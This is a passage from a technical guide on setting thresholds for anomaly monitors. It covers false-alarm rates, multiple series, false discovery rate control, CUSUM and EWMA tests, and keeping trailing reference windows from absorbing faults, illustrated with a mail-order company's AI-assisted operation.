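SecureAuth's *Anomaly detection* lists higher default thresholds for series that can surge. To be flagged, a user's daily spending on AI models must be at least 4.5 robust deviations above its baseline, and an agent's hourly tool calls must be at least 5 above theirs. Each must also exceed the 90th percentile of its own history. If spending were normally distributed with a known centre and spread, a threshold of 4.5 for increases would produce about one false alarm in 300,000 days. The threshold was probably set that high to allow for skewed spending rather than to achieve that rate.

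### Small counts

When a series can take only a few values, only a few false-alarm rates are possible. The company's staff check 40 replies a day and normally correct 5 per cent of them, or 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The chances below assume that replies are independent and that the 5 per cent rate is known.

| Corrections that raise a flag | Lowest score flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
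| 5 or more | 2.2 | 4.8% |
| 6 or more | 2.9 | 1.4% |
| 7 or more | 3.6 | 0.3% |

Corrections are whole numbers, so any threshold between 2.91 and 3.62 has the same effect, flagging a day with 7 corrections but not one with 6. The wrong refund period raised corrections to about 6, which a threshold of 3 just missed. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 would flag that day, but it would also increase false alarms from about one in 300 days to one in 72. That seems worthwhile given how much harm a wrong policy can do.

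No ordinary threshold works for unusually low daily counts, because a day with no corrections scores only −1.5 and happens 13 per cent of the time. The company can notice that staff have stopped correcting replies by adding up the week's corrections. It expects 14 among 280 replies, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a weekly total of zero scores −3.8.

Many small series also contain more zeros than a simple model predicts. Rakitzis, Mamzeridou and Maravelakis (2024), in *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters*, study counts that are always zero on some share φ of occasions and follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ on the rest. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight in an EWMA.) For such a series,

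mean = λ(1 − φ)

variance = λ(1 + λφ)(1 − φ)

Suppose the company's gift-voucher tool is idle on 60 per cent of days and averages two failed calls on the other days. The mean is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the variance is 2 × 2.2 × 0.4 = 1.76, more than double the variance of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. If the company assumes a Poisson distribution and sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean, it will flag days with four or more failures. It would expect to flag 0.9 per cent of days but would actually flag 5.7 per cent. Using the correct variance raises the threshold to five failures, but 2.1 per cent of days would still be flagged. Scoring only the days on which customers use vouchers would be simpler.

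### Days that resemble each other

For an operation that serves the same customers all week, the least safe assumption is that days are independent. A delayed shipment, for example, brings extra requests on Monday and again on Tuesday. This positive dependence has two effects.

It makes the calculated spread too small, because neighbouring days differ less from each other than days far apart do. If r is the average correlation between all pairs of days in the window, then

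expected squared standard deviation = σ² × (1 − r)

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent days, 0.25 between days two apart, and so on, halving each time. In a seven-day window r is 0.24, and the calculated standard deviation is about 13 per cent too low. In a 28-day window r is 0.07, and the error is under 4 per cent. A gap makes the problem worse, as it probably did with the running totals that Noufaily and colleagues used.

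Dependence also makes flags cluster, even if the company knows the true mean and standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5, the day after a false alarm has about a 6 per cent chance of another in the same direction, compared with an ordinary rate of 0.27 per cent for both directions together. The long-run number of flags doesn't change, but more of them fall on successive days, with longer quiet periods in between. Staff who see flags on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday may take the second and third as confirmation of the first, though all three can come from one chance fluctuation. The company should therefore count flags on successive days as one episode when it estimates how much work the monitor causes.

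### From a tolerable number of flags to a threshold

The company can choose a threshold for each series by starting from the number of false alarms its staff will accept. Does and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can lead people to ignore the signals altogether, so the number should be no higher than staff will investigate.

1. Choose a tolerable number of false alarms per month and divide it by 30. For daily requests, the company accepts 0.3 a month, or 1 per cent of days. The other series will add their own.
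2. Look up or calculate the threshold for that rate and window. With 28 days and a score based on the mean and standard deviation, it is 2.82.
3. Run the monitor over past data in their original order, using for each day only the days that would have been in its window.
4. Read the records of the flagged days and set aside those with a known cause. The rest are the best available estimate of false alarms.
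5. If there are too many, look for skewness, a weekly cycle or clustering before raising the threshold.

The second step needs an adjustment if the score uses the median and the scaled MAD. With 28 ordinary days, the scaled MAD is only about as precise as a standard deviation calculated from 11 days. A rough calculation on that basis gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5 to 2 per cent at a threshold of 3. A rate of 1 per cent would need a threshold of about 3.3. Past data are a more reliable guide than this approximation.

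A test on 200 scored days is a limited guide to whether the threshold is right. If the true false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the test produces two false alarms on average, but zero to four is unremarkable, and five or more occur about 5 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 2 per cent, twice the intended one, the count would still be four or fewer in about 63 per cent of such tests. A test of this length can reveal a badly wrong threshold, but it can't distinguish a threshold of 2.8 from one of 3.

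Shuffling the dates of the same records helps show why the monitor raises as many flags as it does. The program puts the 200 days in random order, runs the monitor and counts the flags, then repeats this a thousand times and averages the counts. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the data but breaks any link between neighbouring days. If the shuffled data average 2 flags and the original order gives 7, the excess comes from dependence, a trend or a real disturbance, and assuming a different distribution won't remove it. If both give 7, the shape of the distribution is the more likely cause, and a transformation may help.

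A threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable may miss changes that matter. At 2.82, the monitor flags 15 extra requests on the first day only about one time in eight. If the threshold were low enough to catch them, the monitor would flag ordinary days every week, so a method that adds up deviations over several days works better for changes of that size.

The threshold also has to change with the window's length. A new operation should start with the seven-day threshold and lower it as the window grows. The program can recalculate the threshold each night and store it with the score and the dates in the window. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, recommend keeping such information because estimated figures are often treated as fixed in later decisions. Without it, someone reviewing a score of 3.1 can't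 tell whether it came from a week or a month of data.

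## Counting false alarms across many series

The mail-order company accepts a false alarm on 1 per cent of days in its series of daily requests. It tracks six series, though, and each has its own chance of a false alarm every night. If m series are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of p, then

share of ordinary days with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − p)^m

The table applies this to four false-alarm rates. A threshold of 3 gives a rate of 0.27 per cent when the mean and standard deviation are known, 0.7 per cent with a 28-day window and 3.1 per cent with a 7-day window.

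| Number of series | 0.27% each | 0.7% each | 1% each | 3.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 17% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 13% | 18% | 47% |
| 100 | 24% | 50% | 63% | 96% |

With six series, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, the company can expect one about every 17 days. A company that applied the same rule to 100 series would have one on most days.

### Series that move together

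Real series are rarely independent. For example, a busy day raises the number of requests, tool calls and handovers together. This correlation makes more of the false flags fall on the same days, but their average number is still m × p.

Suppose 20 normally distributed series have known means and standard deviations, and the threshold is 3. If the series are independent, 5.3 per cent of ordinary days have at least one flag, and those days average 1.03 flags. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to 3.8 per cent and the average rises to 1.4, so correlation this strong reduces the number of days with an interruption by less than a third. If the series were exact copies of one another, only 0.27 per cent of days would have a flag, but each of those days would have 20.

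Several flags on one day are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a single chance rise in customer numbers can cause all of them. The company should send one notice a day listing every flagged series.

### How many flags are real

The number of false alarms matters less than how it compares with the number of real problems. Suppose that one day in 200 has a real problem, that the monitor catches 60 per cent of these and that it flags 1 per cent of ordinary days. In 1,000 days there are 5 problem days, of which the monitor flags 3, and 995 ordinary days, of which it flags about 10. So

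share of flagged days with a real problem = 3 / (3 + 9.95) = 23 per cent

More than three-quarters of flags are false, even though the monitor correctly leaves 99 per cent of ordinary days unflagged. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23% |
| Share of problems caught (60%) | 30% | 13% |
| | 100% | 33% |
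| Share of ordinary days flagged (1%) | 2% | 13% |
| | 0.5% | 38% |
| | 0.1% | 75% |
| Frequency of problems (1 day in 200) | 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| | 1 in 50 | 55% |

The ratio of real to false flags is

(frequency of problems × share caught) / (frequency of ordinary days × false-alarm rate)

Doubling the share caught therefore has the same effect as halving the false-alarm rate. Even catching every problem would raise the share of real flags only to 33 per cent. The frequency of problems matters just as much, but increasing it would be undesirable. The false-alarm rate has the most room for improvement.

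Lowering the false-alarm rate means missing more problems. With a 28-day window, raising the threshold from 2.82 to 3.36 cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.27 per cent. For a fault that adds 30 requests, or three true standard deviations, this raises the share of flags that are real from about 22 to 42 per cent but lowers the chance of catching the fault on the first day from 57 to 38 per cent.

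With six series, a much smaller share of flags point to a real problem. If a problem usually shows in only one series, the other five add false alarms but hardly any detections, and only about 5 per cent of flagged days have a real problem.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when they judge a test for it. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, there is one false alarm a day and two thirds of the alarms are real. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58 per cent of the alarms are still real. If it catches both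 intrusions but wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2 per cent of the alarms are real.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits intrusion-detection software. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any sufficiently rare event. A daily monitor has an easier task because it tests a handful of totals instead of 100,000 events, and because problem days, at one in 200, are far more common than intrusions, at one in 50,000 events.

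He also did the calculation for days without an alarm. In the example with one series, an unflagged day has a 99.8 per cent chance of being free of problems, which is only slightly higher than the 99.5 per cent chance for any day.

### Five detectors on data that never changed

These calculations take the false-alarm rate as given. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured it for five common methods of detecting drift, a change in the data that reach a machine-learning model. The test used Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 records that describe people by 14 characteristics such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, a program drew 50 to 500 records at random from the reference data and compared them with that same data, so every alarm was false.

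The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the characteristics at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the day's records from the reference and raises an alarm if the classifier does noticeably better than guessing. The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with an alarm.

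| Records per day | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

PSI did badly on small batches because its usual threshold, 0.2, takes no account of batch size. On unchanged data, chance alone gives the index an average of roughly

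(number of bins − 1) / records per day

With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 records, almost at the threshold, and 0.018 for 500. The KS test accounts for batch size, so its false alarms stayed rare throughout. A company that sets one fixed limit for both large and small series makes the same mistake as PSI users.

A detector can also have no false alarms because it detects nothing. Singh shifted the age column gradually over ten days, with 200 records a day. For a shift of 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90 per cent of the days, PSI on 84, LSDD on 74, adversarial validation on 46 and MMD on none. Because only one column changed, the experiment favoured methods that examine columns one at a time.

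The study used one dataset and five random seeds, so each figure in the table covers only 150 simulated days. An average of 0.2 alarms means one alarm in those 150 days, which is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to nearly 4 per cent. The random draws also had no weekly cycle and no link between one day and the next, so a real operation would probably have more false alarms.

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many, substantially reduced false alarms at some loss of detection. The corrected and uncorrected false-alarm figures for KS, MMD and LSDD are identical at every batch size, and the detection results include no corrected tests. The paper also gives 0.05 divided by 14 as about 0.007, when it is 0.0036. An uncorrected KS test at 5 per cent on each of 14 independent columns would raise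 an alarm on about half of all days, so the software probably applied a correction in both cases.

### A calibrated threshold that failed on unchanged traffic

Even a threshold set on an operation's own past data can fail. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) compared three monitors for a safety classifier, software that labels each exchange with an AI system as safe or unsafe. They calibrated all three on the same drift-free traffic, allowing each a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over a stream of exchanges. They then tested the monitors on 90 more drift-free streams.

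| Monitor | Streams with a false alarm, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| KS test on the classifier's scores | 0 |
| The researchers' own monitor, based on estimated errors | 14 |
| ATC, based on how often the classifier has low confidence | 90 |

ATC failed because of a small difference between two stretches of ordinary traffic. The classifier had low confidence in 6.1 per cent of exchanges in the stretch used to set the threshold, and in 7.3 per cent afterwards. For this test, ATC had to be adapted to add up evidence over 19,000 exchanges, and over that many even a small steady excess crosses the threshold. If the 6.1 per cent came from 2,000 exchanges, the length of the initial period in these tests, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so the difference of 1.2 points was not extraordinary.

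ATC's false alarms on all 90 streams are weaker evidence against it than the count suggests, because the streams were variations on one composed stream and largely repeat a single failure. The other two monitors both detected all 100 simulated attacks, and the researchers' own monitor detected them somewhat earlier. Still, ATC's nominal false-alarm rate was 30 per cent and its actual rate was 100 per cent, on traffic that nobody had changed. Every remedy below starts from a false-alarm rate for each series, so the company has to check that rate on days it didn't use to set the threshold.

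### A stricter threshold for every series

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate the company will accept for the whole monitor by the number of series. If the company has six series and wants flags on no more than 1 per cent of ordinary days, each series is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.17 per cent. The method works however the series are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

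The cost is missed faults. The table assumes a 28-day window and the fault of three standard deviations, visible in one series.

| Number of series | Rate for each | Threshold | Chance of a flag on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.82 | 57% |
| 6 | 0.17% | 3.55 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 4.02 | 20% |

The company can divide the total unequally. It could give refunds half, because a missed refund fault is expensive, and split the rest among the other five series. Dropping a series that has never led to a useful discovery also lowers the threshold for the remaining series.

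### Limiting the share of false flags

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm on a given day. But over years of monitoring, at least one false alarm is almost certain at any fixed threshold. In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false.

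Such methods start with a small allowance of false-alarm probability. Each test uses up some of it, and each flag adds some back. After a long quiet period the allowance has nearly run out, and the threshold becomes so strict that the monitor can't flag anything. This is a serious weakness when, as is typical, fewer than 1 per cent of values are anomalies.

Rebjock and colleagues solve it by letting the past fade. Each day, the weight of all earlier flags shrinks by a factor δ, which guarantees that the false-alarm rate allowed for a test never falls below

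target share of false flags × η × (1 − δ)

where η is a small constant. With a target of 10 per cent and δ at 0.99, this minimum is only 0.1 per cent even if η is as large as 1. That is stricter than the 1 per cent the company uses now.

In simulations with 20,000 values per stream, the older methods stopped detecting anything as anomalies became rarer. The new ones kept detecting anomalies, but a larger share of their flags was false. A test on server data scored each value against a trailing mean and standard deviation, much like the monitor described here. None of the methods kept the ordinary false discovery rate very close to its target, though they came much closer on the version that discounts the past. A fixed threshold offered a similar trade-off between missed anomalies and false flags. The main advantage of the newer methods is that users can set a target share of false flags in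 advance, without a record of which past flags were real.

The false discovery rate is also easy to misread in an operation that is nearly always healthy. When nothing is wrong, every flag is false, so limiting the rate to 10 per cent separately for each day permits a false alarm on as many as 10 per cent of ordinary days. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove a more general version. If nothing ever changes, a person who looks when the first alarm comes sees only false alarms. This holds for any monitor whose average time to a first false alarm is finite, even if that average is 10,000 days.

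One proposal is to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring. To keep the expected share of false flags below 10 per cent over an expected 100 days, a company would set the limit at 0.10 / 100 = 0.001 per day. This also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before the first false alarm if nothing changes. The measure is less misleading than a false discovery rate with no time attached, but the calculation is much harder to explain to staff than a number of false alarms per month.

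### One score for the whole day

A program can also combine all the series into one score and run only one test a day. The simplest version adds the squares of the six scores. If the series are independent and normal with known means and standard deviations, the sum averages 6 and exceeds 16.8 on 1 per cent of ordinary days.

Suppose an update slightly worsens everything and each series scores 1.8. No series comes near its own threshold, but the sum of the squared scores is 6 × 1.8² = 19.4, so the monitor flags the day. If refunds alone score 3 and the squares of the other five scores add up to their usual 5, the sum is 14, and the monitor misses a day that the separate threshold of 2.82 would have flagged. Using the largest of the six scores is better for detecting a large change in one series but worse for detecting small changes across all six, and is nearly the same as a Bonferroni correction.

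Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six more-advanced methods on 100 simulated series. They kept the total size of the change constant but spread it over 1, 25, 50 or all 100 series. Methods designed for changes in a few series detected the change fastest when only one series changed. As more series changed, that advantage shrank, and a method suited to small changes in many series became more competitive. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one method of each kind side by side, though the two would then have to share the permitted false alarms.

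A combined score also requires knowing how the series are correlated, or a busy day will count several times. Six series have 15 pairwise correlations, but 20 have 190, far too many to estimate well from 28 days. Staff also can't tell from the score where to look. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that a combined alarm can come sooner because it doesn't have to identify the series that changed. If the company uses a combined score, the notice should also list the individual scores.

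### Waiting for a second day

Requiring two flagged days in a row removes most false alarms. With a threshold of 3, known limits and independent days, about one day in 270,000 would be the second false alarm in a row in the same direction. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about one in 6,000.

The two-day rule cannot flag a fault that lasts one day, and it delays every other flag by at least a day. It also needs a gap in the window. Without the gap, the second day of 431 requests scored only 1.7, so the rule would have missed a rise that persisted. The rule suits slow problems, such as a gradual increase in handovers, but not refunds.

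### Ranking days for a fixed number of reviews

An organisation with thousands of series may have more flags than its staff can read at any sensible threshold. It can rank the flags each day and have staff start at the top. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) describes such a ranking, built for disease-control experts who could check only a few of the thousands of values that shared the highest possible outlier score. Experts have used it since April 2023 and, by their own account, find outliers worth investigating 9.1 times faster than before. That figure does not measure the share of problems they miss.

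A ranking also fits the way reviewers work. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), which is based partly on interviews with reviewers, describes how they look for unexpected values, consider the context and then decide whether to keep reviewing, often based on how serious the last few values were. The paper finds that ordinary alerts support these tasks poorly at scale.

Staff review about the same number of values each day, however many real problems there are. If five faults occur on a day when staff have time for three reviews, at least two go unreviewed. On a quiet day, staff spend the same time reviewing ordinary variation. The program should rank values by how rarely they occur in their own series, because a score of 3 is much more common in skewed costs than in daily requests. Breaches of fixed limits, such as the $3,000 cap on refunds, have to stay outside the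 ranking so that a busy day can't push them down the list.

A ranking would waste the mail-order company's time. If staff reviewed the most unusual value every week, they would do 52 reviews a year. One day in 200 is a problem day, which is fewer than two a year, so at least 96 per cent of the reviews would find nothing.

### What six series cost the company

The company can reasonably keep its rate of 1 per cent for each series and accept about 21 false alarms a year. If checking one takes 20 minutes, checking them all takes seven hours. The monitor catches about one of the two problems expected in a year, so the checking is worthwhile if a missed problem costs $5,000, even though only one flag in 20 is real. This assumes that staff check the twentieth flag as carefully as the first.

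Fifty series at the same rate would produce a false alarm on about 40 per cent of days, and checking these alarms would take at least 48 hours a year. Most of the series would overlap, so the company should remove the redundant ones before it tightens thresholds.

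## Keeping the reference distribution from drifting

The thresholds and false-alarm rates so far assume that the trailing window contains only ordinary days. But the window moves forward every midnight and takes in the latest day, even if that day had a fault. If a change lasts, its days gradually fill the window and come to count as normal, a process called absorption. This is useful when the change is welcome, such as customer growth, and harmful when it is a fault. The monitor's chance of flagging a change before it is absorbed depends on whether the figure jumps, rises by a fixed amount each day or rises by a fixed percentage each day.

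### A lasting jump

Suppose requests average 400 a day with a standard deviation of 10, and one day they jump to 440 and stay there. That is a jump of d = 4 standard deviations. After k days at the new level, a window of n days has k new days and n − k old ones. The window's mean has risen by kd/n, so the next day is only d(1 − k/n) above it. The mixture of two levels also widens the spread, because the squared distances between the levels and the new mean add up to

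(n − k) × (kd/n)² + k × (d(n − k)/n)² = d²k(n − k)/n

Ordinary variation contributes about n − 1 more, in units of the original variance. Dividing the total by n − 1 and taking the square root gives the window's standard deviation, so

score = d(1 − k/n) / √(1 + d²k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)))

The table applies this to a 28-day window without a gap.

| Days at the new level already in the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of a day with 440 requests |
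|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 401.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 402.9 | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 404.3 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 410 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 420 | 22.7 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 3, the monitor flags the jump for about two days. Adding a two-day gap extends this to four days, and also using the median and scaled MAD extends it to about a week. After that, the monitor stops flagging the jump, even if nobody has acted on it.

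The wider spread also hides later changes. After two weeks, a second fault that adds another 40 requests scores only 2.6, so the monitor doesn't flag it. If staff repair the first fault and requests fall back to 400, the score is −0.9, and the monitor doesn't flag the repair either.

### A steady rise

A figure that rises by the same amount every day may never raise a flag at all. To see why, ignore ordinary variation and let requests grow by b a day. Relative to the starting level, the n days in the window have the values b, 2b, 3b and so on up to nb, and the current day has the value (n + 1)b. The window's mean is b(n + 1)/2, so the current day is also b(n + 1)/2 above the mean. The squared distances within the window add up to b²n(n² − 1)/12. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives

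standard deviation = b√(n(n + 1)/12)

score = (b(n + 1)/2) / (b√(n(n + 1)/12)) = √(3(n + 1)/n)

The b cancels, so the score is the same however steep the rise. With a 28-day window it is √(87/28) = 1.76, well below a threshold of 3. If the company's daily requests grew by one each day, they would go from 400 to 765 in a year without the trend alone triggering a flag. Ordinary variation would still push an occasional day over the threshold, but this becomes rare as the rise gets steeper, because a steeper rise widens the spread.

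The other settings change the score little. A two-day gap raises it to 2.0, and using the median and scaled MAD with the same gap gives 1.6. The mean-based score would not pass 3 until the gap reached 11 days, when the newest day in the reference would be 12 days old.

### Percentage growth

Steady percentage growth can reach the threshold because each day's increase is larger than the last. Let the current value be 1 and let g be the daily growth factor, such as 1.05 for 5 per cent. The days in the window then have the values 1/g, 1/g² and so on down to 1/gⁿ. Their mean m and the sum of their squares Q are

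m = (1 − g⁻ⁿ) / (n(g − 1))

Q = (1 − g⁻²ⁿ) / (g² − 1)

and the score is

score = (1 − m) / √((Q − nm²) / (n − 1))

| Growth per day | Time to double | Score, no gap | Score, two-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 days | 1.85 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14 days | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7 days | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 13% | 5.7 days | 2.99 | 4.1 |
| 14% | 5.3 days | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Without a gap, the monitor flags steady growth only when it reaches about 13 per cent a day, a 31-fold increase over four weeks. With a two-day gap, about 7 per cent is enough. Taking logarithms helps with skewed costs but removes even this protection, because steady percentage growth becomes a straight line and scores 1.76 whatever the growth rate.

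### Keeping or removing flagged days

Keeping flagged days out of the window prevents a jump from widening the spread, but it can also prevent the reference from ever adjusting to a legitimate change. Suppose a new contract permanently raises daily requests from 400 to 460. If the program removes every flagged day, the reference stays at 400 and the upper limit at 430. Only about one day in 740 would fall below that limit and enter the window, so the monitor would flag nearly every day for years.

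With a smaller jump, to 440, about one day in six falls below the limit. These days slowly raise the reference, but they are the quietest ones at the new level.

Automatic removal also affects a series that hasn't changed. Each false alarm removes an extreme but ordinary day from the reference, which narrows the spread and makes the next false alarm more likely. The effect is slight with a threshold of 3, but with a threshold of 2 and a long reference, the false-alarm rate settles at about 15 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent.

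The company therefore needs a person's finding, not the flag itself, to decide whether a day stays. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook of industrial statistics, describes a similar practice for setting up a control chart. Engineers investigate points outside the first limits, discard some of them and recalculate. For the mail-order company, the rules could be these:

| What staff find | What the program does with the day |
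|---|---|
| A cause that has ended, such as a delivery strike | Removes it permanently and records the cause |
| A logging error | Replaces the value with the correct one, or marks it as missing |
| No cause | Keeps it in the window |
| A fault that is still going on | Leaves out every affected day until the repair |
| A lasting change that the company accepts | Restarts the reference from the first day of the change |
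| Nothing yet, because nobody has looked | Leaves it out for seven days, then readmits it and tells the manager |

Days without a known cause stay in the window because most of them are ordinary variation, which the reference has to include. The seven-day limit keeps the window from freezing when staff neglect a flag. When the program removes a day, it should add an older one so that the window still has 28 values and the threshold still fits. If staff have removed more than a quarter of recent days, the operation has probably changed, and restarting makes more sense than removing more days.

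### Restarting after a planned change

A new model version can change several series overnight, and waiting for the window to absorb the difference would mean weeks of inflated spread. The company can restart the reference instead:

1. Before the change, save the old window and write down which series should move, in which direction and by roughly how much.
2. Restart only the series that the change affects. A new model may alter the number of tool calls per request, but the number of customers who write in depends mostly on other things.
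3. For the first seven days, compare each figure with the saved window and with the written expectation. Staff should also read more replies than usual.
4. From the eighth day, score new days against the new version's own days, using the threshold for a window of that length.
5. If the company withdraws the new version, bring back the saved window.

The third step matters most because a fault present from the first day of a new version becomes part of the new reference, and the monitor will flag its repair rather than the fault. If the company moves customers to the new version gradually, it should record the two versions as separate series, or the changing mix of versions will look like a slow rise.

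### Adding up small deviations

All these rules begin with a flag or a planned change, so they do nothing about a slow rise that nobody expected. To detect one, the company needs a second test with a frozen reference. This is a mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ from a chosen past period, which change only when somebody decides to change them. A trailing window changes its limits every day, but NIST advises changing a chart's limits only for a compelling reason, because frequent changes defeat the purpose of comparing the present with the past.

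The usual companion test is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up deviations from the frozen mean, so many small ones in the same direction eventually count as much as one large one:

z = (day's value − μ₀) / σ₀

high sum = max(0, previous high sum + z − k)

low sum = max(0, previous low sum − z − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the test raises a flag when either exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sums drift back to zero when nothing has changed. The common rule of thumb, which NIST repeats, sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect and h to 4 or 5, both in standard deviations.

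An EWMA, the running average that gives the most weight to recent days, can do the same job if it starts from the frozen mean. Its limits are

μ₀ ± 3σ₀√(λ / (2 − λ))

where λ is the weight of the newest day. NIST gives 0.2 to 0.3 as the usual range. The example below uses a frozen mean of 400, a standard deviation of 10, k = 0.5, h = 5 and λ = 0.2, which puts the EWMA limits at 390 and 410. From the fourth day, a fault adds about 12 requests a day.

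| Day | Requests | z | High sum | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 | −0.6 | 0 | 398.8 |
| 2 | 407 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 400.4 |
| 3 | 398 | −0.2 | 0 | 400.0 |
| 4 | 413 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 402.6 |
| 5 | 405 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 403.0 |
| 6 | 418 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 406.0 |
| 7 | 409 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 406.6 |
| 8 | 421 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 409.5 |
| 9 | 402 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 408.0 |
| 10 | 415 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 409.4 |
| 11 | 411 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 409.7 |

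No single day comes near a threshold of 3, but the high sum passes 5 on day 11, the eighth day of the fault. The sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the change began on day 4, so staff know which updates to examine. The EWMA is just below its limit on day 11, and another day with at least 412 requests would push it over.

The average run lengths show where each test works best. The CUSUM figures below use h = 5 and k = 0.5. NIST's average run length of 930 days when nothing has changed is for monitoring in one direction only, and watching both directions halves it.

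| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Single-day threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 days | 371 days |
| 0.25 | 140 days | 281 days |
| 1 | 10.4 days | 44 days |
| 2 | 4.0 days | 6.3 days |
| 3 | 2.6 days | 2.0 days |
| 4 | 2.0 days | 1.2 days |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the single-day test and detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. The single-day test detects large jumps faster. In NIST's worked example, a process average jumps by about four standard deviations. The first value after the jump is more than five standard deviations from the target, but the CUSUM doesn't flag the change until the second. The company should therefore run both tests. With six series, the CUSUM would add about five false alarms a year.

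The table assumes that the frozen mean is exact. A mean estimated from 28 days is typically off by 0.19 standard deviations, and about one time in five it is off by more than 0.25. The CUSUM adds this error again every day. If the series has not changed but the frozen mean is off by 0.25, false alarms come every 140 days on average instead of every 465. With a 100-day reference, the chance of an error larger than 0.25 falls to about 1 per cent. Until the company has that many unchanged days, it can raise h and accept slower detection.

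After a restart, the sums can begin at a positive value, often half the limit, so that they reach the limit sooner if a fault is already present. This head start has little effect when nothing is wrong, according to *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, part of the documentation for the statistics program JMP.

Developers already use CUSUM to monitor AI systems. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews its use in medicine. In one study it covers, researchers measured the distance between recent audio recordings and earlier ones, then added up those distances to find drift in COVID-19 detection models.

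### Run rules and their false alarms

A simpler way to notice small shifts is to look for patterns in successive days. The Western Electric rules, from the company where Shewhart drew his first chart, flag a process in four situations:

- one value more than three standard deviations from the mean
- two of three successive values more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
- four of five successive values more than one standard deviation away, on the same side
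- eight successive values on the same side of the mean

In the worked run, days 4 to 11 are all above 400, so the last rule raises its flag on day 11, the same day as the CUSUM.

Each pattern rarely occurs by chance, but checking for several makes a false alarm more likely. NIST reports that using all four rules increases false alarms from one in 371 values to about one in 92. For six series, that is about 24 false alarms a year instead of 6. Some users keep the extra rules but follow up their flags less thoroughly. This seems worse than using a CUSUM, which detects small shifts with fewer false alarms.

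With a trailing window, run rules are useful only for catching a straight-line rise. Such a rise scores only 1.76, but it does so every day, so every day lies above the window's mean and the eight-day rule catches it. However, successive days share most of their window. If the window's mean happens to be low, several ordinary days in a row will lie above it, and runs will occur more often than the standard figures suggest.

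### CUSUM against the trailing-window rules

The best direct comparison of the two approaches comes from disease surveillance. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, simulated daily case counts with different averages, seasonal cycles and amounts of random variation. They added outbreaks that rose and fell linearly over 3 to 15 days. They set every method to average 100 days before its first false alarm, which makes the detection rates comparable.

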